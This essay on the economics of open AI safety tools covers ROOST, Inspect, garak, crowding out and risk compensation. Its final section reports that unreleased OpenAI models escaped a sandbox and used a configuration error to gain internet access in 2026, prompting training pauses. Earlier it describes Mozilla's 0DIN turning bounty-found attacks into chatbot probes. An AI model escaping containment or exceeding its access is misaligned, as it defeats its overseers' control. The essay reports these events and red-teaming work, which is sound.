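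The social network Bluesky uses Osprey daily. ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports over 45 million events and 100,000 enforcement actions a day. Discord also uses Osprey, and the messaging platform Kyodo uses Coop. These are ROOST's own accounts of its success, but an active user on Bluesky's scale would be difficult to invent.

None of this shows that donors will pay to prevent a catastrophe. Osprey and Coop mostly help platforms moderate what people post, and American law already requires online services to report child abuse material they find. ROOST's corporate backers therefore helped pay for software that makes a legal duty cheaper to meet. That is a sensible use of their money, but the law had already created demand for such tools.

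### Governments

The UK's AI Security Institute has to test models, so it needed testing software like Inspect whether or not anyone else would use it. Britain had enough reason to pay for it alone, as the United States did with polio vaccine. Sharing the software then cost very little, and the institute released the code in May 2024.

Outsiders offset some of the cost by contributing work. By the end of that year, more than 50 people had contributed to the framework, some from frontier labs and other governments' institutes. According to UK AISI, its creator, JJ Allaire, has since accepted contributions from hundreds of users.

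*Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, decided to replace its own testing software with the free framework. Apollo had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software, but after trying Inspect for three months it chose to build all new tests there. One reason was to avoid duplicating work, such as the engineering needed to run tests at a larger scale. Sharing that work gives engineers at every group that adopts Inspect more time to write tests.

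British taxpayers pay for Inspect, a tool that American labs use, and a minister looking for savings could reasonably ask why. An institute's tools also depend on its government's priorities. In February 2025 ministers renamed Inspect's developer, the AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute and directed it further towards crime and national security. Inspect is general enough to survive such a change, but a tool for measuring biased decisions might not have survived it.

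### Companies that earn their money elsewhere

Nvidia develops garak, the vulnerability scanner, and gives it away. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever a company that was worried about jailbreaks decides to build an AI product. Economists call two goods complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky used this idea to explain why IBM was paying for free software. IBM was turning into a consulting business, and companies that spend less on software have more to spend on consultants.

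Suppose a scanner costs $2 million a year to develop, and 40 companies would each pay $50,000 a year for it. A firm that sold it would just break even. If a chip maker gives it away, perhaps 1,000 companies use it and 50 of them go ahead with AI projects they would otherwise have dropped. If each of those projects brings the chip maker $100,000 in profit, the total is $5 million, which more than covers the $2 million cost of the scanner. A startup that sells only scanners couldn't do this because it has no other product to profit from.

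The example is hypothetical, and the motive is inferred from what Nvidia sells. If the inference is right, it also suggests that Nvidia won't pay for a tool that would persuade customers to wait, since a chip maker has no commercial reason to give one away.

Discord's gift of Osprey needs another explanation, because Discord doesn't sell anything that becomes more valuable when Bluesky catches spammers. A Discord executive said in the Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey* that such tools "shouldn't be a competitive advantage, but a shared foundation". People don't pick a chat service for its rules engine, so Discord gave up little by publishing it. Discord also benefited from the release, since it has adopted the improved public version on its own platform, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey v1.0*.

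OpenAI's motive is harder to identify, because a free classifier makes open models safer to use, and those models compete with the ones OpenAI charges for. The company may want goodwill, or it may worry about a scandal that would hurt every lab. It may also have a decent motive as well as a commercial one.

Companies that donate code give away what they already built for themselves, so the public gets solutions to problems that large platforms have solved, which may not be the ones that most need solving. François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*, acknowledged that some of the most urgently needed open tools were still unavailable, especially for child safety. In its roadmap, ROOST describes software that can detect new abuse images, as opposed to copies of known ones, as an urgent need. But it rules out building any new detection tools itself and invites partners to work on the problem instead.

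### Selling early access

Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, runs a bounty programme that pays researchers who find new ways to attack AI systems. It turns their discoveries into probes, which are packaged attacks that anyone can run against a chatbot. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced a free scanner with 179 probes for 35 families of vulnerability, and six more exclusively from the bounty programme. Mozilla built the scanner on garak, another free tool, which reduced the cost of development.

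The paid edition includes nearly 500 probes for attacks that the public hasn't seen yet. Mozilla also runs this edition for its customers, which suits companies that don't want to manage the software themselves. As Mozilla discloses the attacks over time, it adds probes to the free scanner. Customers therefore pay for earlier access to the newest probes, which are a club good until disclosure makes them a public good.

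This arrangement gives the seller a steady reason to keep finding attacks, which a one-off grant doesn't. It also gives paying customers earlier access to information that a small charity running a chatbot needs just as much. Some delay makes sense for security, because publishing an attack lets anyone use it. But the seller earns more if the delay is long, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it is for safety. Mozilla argues that keeping its tools private would strengthen 0DIN only slightly and leave the rest of the internet weaker. Mozilla is probably sincere, though a company that depended on the income might disagree.

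### Compulsory insurance

The other payers all choose to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a law that would require each of the largest AI developers to carry roughly $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The law would forbid them to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive has no more interest in shared research than its parent does.

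Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse. In conversation, insurers indicated that premiums would be around 6–10% of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and that too few insurers would be willing to cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore press the AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, it could compel insurance companies to cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association. Trout thinks the threat of this association, which would charge more, would help persuade developers to form the mutual.

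Either body would have a reason to pay for safety research. In the earlier example, four firms acting alone bought 2 units of testing, although 8 would have been best for them. A mutual that insures all four saves money on every accident it prevents, whichever firm would have had it, so it would buy all 8. If courts make the firms compensate outsiders, it might buy the ninth unit as well. American car insurers set a precedent when they developed tests of how well cars protect people in a crash, long before the federal safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

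If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at 6%, they would pay $600 million a year in total. If the mutual spent a twentieth of that on research, that would be $30 million a year, slightly more than ROOST raised for its first four years. This estimate is generous because it uses a rate insurers suggested for much smaller policies and assumes the mutual would choose to spend that share on research.

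An insurer wants to reduce what it pays out, and it can do that by helping customers bury evidence as well as by reducing harm. A negligence rule could also discourage it from looking for better safeguards. Under that rule, a firm pays only if it was less careful than it should have been, and courts often judge that by what the rest of the industry does. If an insurer that covers the whole industry discovered a better safeguard, customers that didn't adopt it would start to look careless, and the insurer could lose money. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

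Collecting the money isn't enough. The American oil industry pays a fixed tax per barrel into a fund for spills, and Trout regards such funds as the worst option for incentives, because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. A mutual might also keep its findings for its members, which would make the research a club good. The scheme is still a proposal for the frontier AI industry.

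### Paying for upkeep

Software needs maintenance after its release because the code it depends on changes and users find bugs. Safety tools also have to keep up with changing attacks. If a scanner costs $2 million to build and $400,000 a year to maintain, after five years its upkeep will have cost as much as building it, while attracting less publicity than the launch.

OpenSSL is the usual cautionary example of underfunded open-source software. Much of the web relied on this free encryption library in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The foundation behind OpenSSL had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who ran it, and it had one full-time developer. Within weeks, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others had pledged several million dollars to support OpenSSL and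 similar projects. They could have afforded to do so earlier, but each had been able to rely on others to do the work.

Upkeep is also harder to share than code, because a maintainer's time, like an auditor's, is a private good. Every new user may send bug reports and proposed changes that somebody has to read, so a popular free tool can wear out its maintainers.

Something like this may be happening with Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on Inspect. The tests come from many research teams, and Manifund's *Inspect Evals* describes the alternative as running "unmaintained research code" from each team's own repository. The maintainers bring each test up to a common standard and correct it as users report problems. Users include the UK and US governments' testing institutes and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The maintainers improve their own maintenance tools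 only when they have the capacity. A London nonprofit now looks after the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. Other users can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it.

ROOST has taken on abandoned tools as well as new ones. François lists reviving "orphaned but critical projects" among the four ways it built up its collection in 2025. But in May 2026, more than a year after raising its $27 million, ROOST had still not hired any full-time engineers for its development team. The work then planned for Osprey and Coop included maintenance that users would notice mainly if it were neglected, such as closing security holes and replacing outdated components.

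ROOST nevertheless released Coop 1.0 and a smaller update to Osprey in the following months. In *Osprey 1.1.0*, Shen thanks 19 contributors, ten of them new to the project, though the list includes Shen, ROOST's head of product. Volunteers and user companies can evidently maintain a tool for a while. It presumably helps that Discord and Bluesky run Osprey every day and would suffer if it broke.

A funder that wants a tool to last might therefore look for one that some organisation can't operate without. Inspect meets that criterion as long as the UK government keeps testing models, and the 0DIN scanner does as long as Mozilla sells new probes. A research prototype on an 18-month grant starts without such a user, so its developers need to find one or win another grant.

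### Nonprofit or startup

Some people who want to build safety tools think they should start a company, because startups can raise more money. Venture capitalists invested an estimated $190 billion in AI in 2025, and one young AI company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, more than six times what ROOST raised for four years of work. A startup can also offer its first employees shares, which a nonprofit can't. If one investor loses interest, a startup can ask many others, whereas safety nonprofits rely on a handful of funders who tend to know each other.

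Reaching users may matter even more. To adopt a method from a research paper, an executive has to believe that an unfamiliar risk is real and that an unfamiliar method would reduce it, whereas buying a product is an ordinary budget decision. Vendors whose software runs in thousands of other companies' systems also see new attacks early, and governments can more easily require a safeguard that is already on sale.

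Critics reply that a startup has to build what customers will pay for, and hardly any customer will pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developers. Startups also have a reason to keep their findings secret. Defenders of startups answer that a secret finding is better than no finding. That is true if the startup brings new people and money into safety, but not if it hires researchers away from nonprofits that would have published their work.

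Critics add that safety companies tend to drift towards whatever sells. The usual example is Anthropic, whose founders set it up with safety as its purpose and which now builds some of the most capable models in the world. People disagree about whether that was a bad outcome, and one company isn't enough to establish a pattern. Nonprofits also drift, towards whatever pleases their funders, probably with less publicity.

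Coop, now free, began as a commercial product built by Cove. ROOST credits some of the design of its review screens to what Cove learned from selling it. That commercial origin also made the software awkward for small teams to install and run themselves, so ROOST spent months simplifying it. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, one unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users estimates that running its own copy has cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. The estimate may leave out the cost of the engineers who keep that copy running. If it is even roughly right, some vendor has lost a large customer to a free product, and investors may hesitate to back another company like Cove.

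## Whether free tools replace firms' own safety spending

The organisation that used Coop to cut its bill for safety tools by about 95% now spends less on safety, but it may be just as safe as before. Economists call it crowding out when a firm reduces its own safety spending because someone else supplies safety. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on safety and receives a free tool worth $4 million to it. If the firm cuts its budget to $6 million, crowding out is complete, and the firm is as safe as it was. If it cuts the budget to $9 million, crowding out is 25%, and the other $3 million of the tool's value becomes extra safety.

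When crowding out is complete, the firm can put the $4 million to some other use, so the money isn't always wasted. But a donor who paid for the tool to make AI safer has in effect given money to the firm's shareholders.

### The neutrality result

Crowding out is complete in one of the best-known models of public goods. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian published the model in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), extending a result Peter Warr proved in 1983. Each person in the model splits their income between themselves and a public good. They care how much they keep and how much of the good is supplied in total, but not who pays for it.

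Suppose three donors give a safety nonprofit $200,000 in gifts of $100,000, $60,000 and $40,000. The government then taxes each donor $30,000 and gives the $90,000 to the same nonprofit. If each donor gives $30,000 less, the nonprofit still has $200,000 and each donor keeps as much as before. The donors chose that combination before the tax, and the tax makes no better one available, so they stay with it. The government's $90,000 replaces private gifts and adds nothing to the total, which is complete crowding out. Moving income from one donor to another also leaves the total unchanged, because one gives more and the other gives less by the same amount. Economists call these results neutrality. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in their *Guest editor's introduction* to a journal issue for the paper's twentieth anniversary, list complete crowding out among the paper's surprises, which were "startling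 at the time".

According to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the model and its successors (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019), the result holds only if the government takes money solely from people who already give, and no more than each was giving. In the example, a tax of $50,000 would break neutrality because the donor who gave $40,000 could cut that gift by only $40,000. Most of the British taxpayers who pay for Inspect had presumably never given money to AI safety, so they had no gift to cut.

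Neutrality also requires donors to understand that their taxes pay for the good and, according to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, to ignore any effect of their gifts on the relative prices of other goods. The economists Barbieri and Malueg find that when donors have private information, crowding out can be partial, complete or more than complete.

Crowding out also depends on where the new money comes from. A donor with an income of $400,000, for example, might want the public good to receive a quarter of the sum of her income and other people's gifts to it. Alone, she gives $100,000. If a foundation gives $40,000 of its own money, she wants a total of $110,000 and gives $70,000, so crowding out is 75%. If the government instead taxes her $40,000 and spends it on the good, she still wants a total of $100,000 and gives $60,000, so crowding out is complete. It is only partial with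 the foundation's gift because that gift makes her better off, and she spends part of the gain on the public good.

### Warm glow

Donors usually cut back by less than the 1986 model predicts. In *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Douglas Bernheim argued that assuming people care about their own gifts only as part of the total has "untenable implications". James Andreoni then proposed that people also enjoy the act of giving, an effect he called warm glow. Paying a tax doesn't give them that pleasure, so it is a poor substitute for a gift.

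In a laboratory experiment Andreoni published in 1993, a compulsory contribution of $2 reduced voluntary contributions by $1.43, or 71%. Gary Bolton and Elena Katok moved $3 from the giver to the recipient before the giver chose an amount to give, and the average gift fell by only 86 cents, or 29%. Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied donations outside the laboratory and estimated this kind of crowding out at between 0% and 30%.

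It is hard to tell from such figures how much warm glow people feel. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) point out in *Why Do People Give?* that crowding out depends on how much others already give, so a single measurement fits many different motives. They therefore measured it at different levels of giving by others and found that it fell as others gave more, which fits a mixture of warm glow and concern for the cause. But in the version they circulated in 2014, they judged the warm glow to be weak and thought people gave largely out of concern for the cause.

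Firms probably fit the 1986 model better than donors do. A firm that can borrow has no reason to buy more safety just because it gets richer. It buys safety until the next unit costs more than it saves. In the earlier example, four firms bought 2 units of safety testing between them. If a nonprofit donated 2 units, the firms would buy none and the total would still be 2, even though the nonprofit's money came from outside the industry. But firms may have a commercial version of warm glow, since a lab's own safety research can impress recruits and regulators in a way that someone else's tool can't.

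### Tsoy's model of providers and firms

Tsoy's model applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies. One provider supplies a language model to two or more competing firms, which build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies pay for such accidents through fines or lost reputation. The provider doesn't, but it can charge more for a safer model. They act in this order:

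1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone maximises profit at each step and knows what happened in the earlier ones.

Tsoy measures safety investment in data points for safety training. The provider's *n* data points help every firm, but less than the firm's own data would, because they fit its business less closely. They are worth *n*^*ρ* of the firm's own points, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. A firm that adds *k* points of its own therefore reaches a safety level of *k* + *n*^*ρ*. It chooses *k* to keep the sum of its accident losses and its safety costs as low as possible:

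*Ab* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β* + *λk*.

Here *λ* is the price of a data point, and *β* is how quickly more data reduces accidents. The size of the losses depends on *b*, the extra cost from accidents when a firm has little safety data, and on *A*, the profit the firm loses when its costs rise.

The firm stops investing when another data point would save it less than *λ*. That happens at the level

*k*ₘ = (*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)),

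which is the level it would choose alone. The provider's contribution counts towards this level, so the firm adds only the difference:

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*).

Crowding out is therefore complete until the provider's contribution reaches *k*ₘ, so the product's safety doesn't change. Beyond that point the firm has no safety spending left to cut, and each further investment by the provider makes the product safer.

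Competition affects *k*ₘ in two ways. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If *β* = 1 and the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas give a *k*ₘ 15% above the industry's most profitable level with two firms and 53% above it with five. But more competition also reduces each firm's sales, leaving each with less to protect, so each firm's *k*ₘ is 17% lower with five firms than with two. Customers could therefore get less safety in the five-firm market, even though its firms overspend more by the industry-profit measure.

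Tsoy also compares the firms' choices with market welfare, which includes consumers' gains from the products but not the direct harm accidents cause them. By this standard, firms with moderately similar products overspend only if there are at least eight of them.

The provider may spend too little, because its safety work helps every firm but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Take 100 firms with a *k*ₘ of 100, let *ρ* = 0.5, and let a data point cost everyone the same. The industry would do best if the provider invested 2,500 points, which would be worth 50 to each firm. With equal bargaining power and a subscription fee, the provider invests only 625, worth 25 to each firm. Each firm then adds 75 points of its own instead of 50 to reach 100. The products are equally safe, but the provider and firms together invest about 8,100 points instead of 7,500, because 100 firms repeat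 work that the provider could have done once. The provider's underinvestment can make products less safe only if the firms wouldn't make up the difference themselves.

### A free tool for a careful and a careless firm

Tsoy's paper doesn't consider nonprofits, so I extend it here by putting a nonprofit in the provider's place. This suits firms that build on open models. In an appendix, Tsoy treats such firms as having no provider to do extra safety training, so they reach only the level they pay for. Another appendix lets firms have different values of *k*ₘ. Here, a careful firm is one that invests a lot in safety compared with its rivals, and a careless firm is one that invests little.

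Suppose the nonprofit releases a tool with *n* = 2,500 and *ρ* = 0.5, so the tool is worth 50 to each firm. The careful firm has a *k*ₘ of 100 and the careless firm has a *k*ₘ of 20. Both adopt the tool at no cost.

| | Own effort before | Own effort after | Safety level before | Safety level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful firm** | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| **Careless firm** | 20 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

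The careful firm halves its own effort and is as safe as before. The careless firm stops its own safety work, but its product becomes much safer. With *β* = 1, the avoidable part of its accident losses falls by 60%. The two firms' combined spending falls from 120 to 50, so a donor who looked only at spending might think that the gift had failed.

The assumption that adoption costs nothing matters. With *β* = 1, the tool saves the careful firm 50 but the careless firm only 32 (20 in effort and 12 in accident losses). If installation cost 40, only the careful firm would adopt the tool, and nobody would be safer. The example also leaves out the possibility that firms respond to better safety by taking more risks.

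If the firms buy their model from a commercial provider, the provider may benefit from the gift too. In the example with 100 firms, the provider invested 625 points. If a nonprofit contributed 400 points of the same kind, the provider would cut its own investment to 225, and no product would be safer. The provider could also raise its fees. Tsoy assumes that the provider and the firm split the firm's gain from using the model. With equal bargaining power, the provider would therefore get half of any savings from a tool that works only with that model.

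A minimum safety standard would limit such cuts. Tsoy finds that firms below the standard add enough safety to meet it. With a standard of 60, the careless firm would have to add 10 points if it used the free tool and all 60 if it didn't. Tsoy warns that strict standards reduce profits and may lead firms to give up on the technology. A free tool makes that less likely. However, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which regulators don't have.

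Some tools make a firm's safety work cheaper instead of replacing it. For example, somebody has to write a test for a problem before Inspect can find it. In the formula, such a tool lowers *λ*, as a government subsidy would. If *β* = 1 and the price of safety work falls by three quarters, *k*ₘ doubles. The careful firm's safety work rises from 100 to 200 and the careless firm's from 20 to 40, although each spends half as much as before. Safety spending can therefore fall even when firms do more safety work. The careless firm is less safe with this tool than with the one that does the work for it.

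Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. Researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes. A cautious guess based on the formula is that firms' *k*ₘ for preventing a catastrophe is probably low, because they would bear only a small part of its cost. If so, they would have little spending to cut, and crowding out is a smaller worry for tools against catastrophic risks than for tools that make chatbots more reliable.

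### When firms share one system

In Tsoy's model, a firm's safety work protects only its own product, so, for example, a travel agency's customers are no worse off if another agency's chatbot is unsafe. In Varian's reliability model, everyone depends on the same system.

Under the sum rule, free help crowds out everyone's own work completely, up to the level that the most concerned participant wants. Under the weakest-link rule, free help can raise the system's safety even if firms stop their own work. Suppose a careful firm wants a safety level of 100 and a careless firm wants 20. The careful firm gains nothing by exceeding the careless one, so both stop at 20. If both adopt a free tool worth 50, they stop their own safety work, but the system rises to 50. The tool also rules out the outcome in which both firms stay at zero, since neither can fall below 50.

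If only the careful firm adopted the tool, the system's safety would stay at 20. If only the careless firm adopted it, the careful firm would raise its own effort from 20 to 50, because the extra effort would no longer be wasted. This is the reverse of crowding out, since giving one firm a free tool leads another to spend more. Tsoy's model better fits harms like a chatbot's bad advice, while the weakest-link model is better for a disaster that any one lab could cause for everyone.

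Varian also considers how the order of moves matters when reliability depends on total effort. Suppose a donor values a working system at 20 times the cost of a unit of effort, and a firm values it at 10 times. With the reliability curve from the earlier example, the donor acting alone would make the system work 95% of the time, and the firm acting alone would make it work 90% of the time. If the firm commits first, it does nothing, because it knows the donor will pay for 95%. If the donor commits first, it can give nothing and leave the firm to pay for 90%. The donor prefers this because the money it saves is worth more to it than the small loss of reliability.

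Varian concludes that the party with less to gain should act first if the goal is the most reliable system. When that party is the firm, the order that produces the most safety also leaves the donor paying for all of it. Refusing to pay works only if the firm believes the refusal, and a nonprofit that exists to make AI safer might struggle to convince it.

### Evidence from public research funding

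Governments have paid for research in other industries for decades, and economists have tried to measure whether firms then spend less on their own research. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of such studies, which covered single laboratories, firms, industries and whole countries. They called the overall findings "ambivalent" and criticised the literature for not making clear enough what "experiment" the investigators had in mind.

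Public agencies tend to fund firms with promising projects, and those firms might have increased their own spending anyway. Comparing them with unfunded firms can therefore make it look as if public money encouraged private spending even if it had no effect. An ideal experiment would avoid this problem by choosing which firms to fund at random.

The more recent studies typically find that public subsidies increase firms' own research spending, and they agree more than the older ones did that tax credits do too. This evidence counts against the idea that public money always replaces private money, but it applies poorly to many free safety tools. A subsidy usually pays part of the cost of a firm's own research, so the firm has to do the research to receive the money. In Tsoy's formula, a subsidy lowers *λ* and leads the firm to do more safety work. A free classifier raises *n*, and the firm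 can use it without doing any research. The subsidy studies are a better guide to tools like Inspect, which firms have to combine with their own work.

None of these studies covered AI labs, and Tsoy's results are purely theoretical. A direct test would compare labs' safety spending before and after some of them adopted a free tool. This would be difficult because much safety work also improves the product, and a lab's budget may change for many other reasons in the same year. The test would also have to track staff, since engineers who no longer maintain a tool may move to other safety work.

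When Apollo Research switched to Inspect, it probably used the engineering time it saved to run more tests, because testing is its business. A lab that also sells a chatbot could instead move the engineers it no longer needed for testing tools to its product team.

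## Whether cheaper safety leads developers to take more risk

A lab that adopts a free safety tool may cut its own safety budget, an effect called crowding out. But it could also keep the budget and use the extra safety to release a more capable model, or to release one sooner. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose a lab refuses to release any model that it thinks has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and it estimates the chance for its newest model at 3%. A free filter lowers the estimate to 0.9%, so the lab releases the model. The lab hasn't cut its safety spending, but the public now faces a 0.9% risk that it wouldn't have faced without the filter.

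Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots more reliable, which may have made labs comfortable taking more risk by releasing more capable ones than they otherwise would have. Nobody knows how large any such effect was.

### Car safety and motor racing

The best-known evidence about risk compensation concerns cars. In the mid to late 1960s the American government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that better-protected drivers took more risks. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* reports that he found fewer deaths inside cars but more among pedestrians and motorcyclists, so the rules saved no lives overall. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a version for a Washington think tank, Peltzman described the evidence more cautiously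 as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

It is hard to deny that safety affects how much risk people take. If every steering wheel had a spike pointing at the driver's chest, people would drive more slowly. The dispute is about the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined Peltzman's assumptions, model and data and found his conclusions unwarranted. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the devices' direct protection was far larger. *Unintended Consequences*, an article from Peltzman's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that he accepted some criticisms of his data. It adds that seat belts saved lives, though riskier driving cancelled part of the gain.

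Later researchers studied laws that require people to wear seat belts, which American states adopted at different times. If belts make drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die after such a law. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for this. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. It found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5–9%, and most of its estimates show no change in deaths among people outside cars. A few show a rise, mainly those that give populous states more weight, so belts may still lead drivers to take some additional risk.

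Compensation is also hard to measure. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that nobody in a crash test is in danger, so the test can't capture how a real driver would respond to feeling safer. Police reports cover only people who crashed, so they miss drivers who avoided one. Maheshri and Winston also cite their earlier work with Fred Mannering, which found that riskier driving seemed to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

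The evidence is stronger in motor racing. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Total injuries still fell, according to the paper's conclusion as quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010). *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One's safety changes of 1963–1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which would mean that riskier driving fully offset the safety gains.

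Racing drivers probably compensate more than commuters because they have more to gain. A little extra speed can win a race, while reckless driving saves a commuter only a few minutes.

### A model with one developer

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell worked out a model of risk compensation in which safety work can make a catastrophe more likely. People outside an AI developer do an amount of safety work *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which measures how capable a system it deploys and how widely. The system either causes a catastrophe or is safe, and the probability that everyone survives is

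*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*).

More capability lowers this probability and more safety work raises it. Doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The developer values a catastrophe at zero and survival at *C* + *k*. Here *k* is the value of life without the system compared with catastrophe, measured in the same units as the gains from capability. If *k* = 1, for example, one unit of capability makes survival twice as valuable to the developer as it would be with no system at all. The developer chooses *C* to maximise its expected payoff:

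*P*(*C* + *k*) = exp(−*C*/*S*) · (*C* + *k*).

A small increase in capability makes survival more valuable but also less likely. The developer keeps going until the two effects balance. Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives 1 = (*C* + *k*)/*S*, so

*C* = *S* − *k* and *P* = exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

If *S* is less than *k*, even the smallest deployment isn't worth the danger. The developer deploys nothing and everyone survives.

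Now let *k* = 1. At *S* = 1 the developer still deploys nothing, so survival is certain. When outsiders double their safety work to 2, the developer deploys one unit of capability and the chance of survival falls to about 0.61. At *S* = 4 the developer deploys three units and the chance falls to 0.47. If the developer had stayed at one unit, the increase in safety work from 2 to 4 would have raised the chance from 0.61 to 0.78.

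The developer's choice is reasonable by its own standards. Its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.9, because it gets enough extra value from the system to justify the risk. But if the public values life without the system at 10 instead of 1, the public's expected payoff falls from 10 to 6.7 and then to 6.1, so the safety work helps the developer at everyone else's expense.

In this model, doubling the amount of safety work, *S*, lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same risk. If *k* = 0, the developer increases capability by exactly that much, and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work outsiders do. If *k* is above zero, the developer increases capability by more than that, so the risk rises. More safety work improves the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, which means that the developer considers life without AI worse than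 the catastrophe, a view few people would share.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the formula for survival. If *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* = 1, the chance of survival falls from 0.89 at *S* = 1 to 0.85 at *S* = 2 and 0.81 at *S* = 4. Safety work still reduces the chance of survival, but by much less. Nobody knows the right formula for AI, so these numbers illustrate how compensation works and aren't forecasts.

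### When more safety work starts to help

The developer in this model always wants more capability. Real developers face costs, and at some point a more powerful or more widely used system isn't worth building even if it is perfectly safe. Suppose that point is *C* = 3. With *k* = 1 again, the results are:

| Safety work *S* | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
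|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the limit, the chance of survival falls and then rises as safety work increases. Safety work first makes deployment worthwhile, which introduces a new risk. Once the developer has all the capability it wants, further safety work only reduces that risk. The chance of survival recovers slowly, returning to 0.61 only at *S* = 6, three times the amount of safety work at which it first reached that level.

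Trammell gives the example of aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Instead, planes became safe enough to carry passengers, and later improvements made each flight much safer. He also gives the example of heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, presumably because its dangers keep most people away. A safer version, only as dangerous as alcohol, might attract so many users that it killed more people than alcohol does.

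A fixed limit is artificial. The gains from capability probably shrink gradually, so developers would still take a little more risk as safety improved, even at high levels of safety. Airlines with slightly safer planes, for instance, might fly in slightly worse weather, but that would cancel only a small part of the improvement.

### What has to be true of developers

Safety work can backfire in this model because outsiders act before the developer does. If the developer had already committed to one unit of capability, extra safety work could only help. In practice developers respond after a delay, so a new tool reduces risk in the meantime. The delay also makes it hard to notice when developers respond by taking more risk. A lab whose plans haven't changed a month after a researcher publishes a safety method may still change them later.

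The developer must also be holding back a lot because of the danger, and the gains from further capability must still be large. A lab that expected a stronger system to cure diseases but feared losing control of it would meet both conditions. A lab that already deploys everything it can build isn't holding back, so a safety tool would not lead it to deploy more. In the table, such a lab would start at the limit of 3, and each increase in *S* would make survival more likely.

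Critics replied to Trammell that AI developers looked much more like the second lab. They showed little restraint, so they had little to relax as safety improved, and safety work reduced risk as one would normally expect. Trammell largely agreed about the systems of 2024, but he expected restraint to grow if future systems offered enormous benefits along with serious danger. His critics accepted that this was possible, but added that safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which would make it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer presses ahead alone.

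### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Two years later, the reply is harder to defend in that form. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

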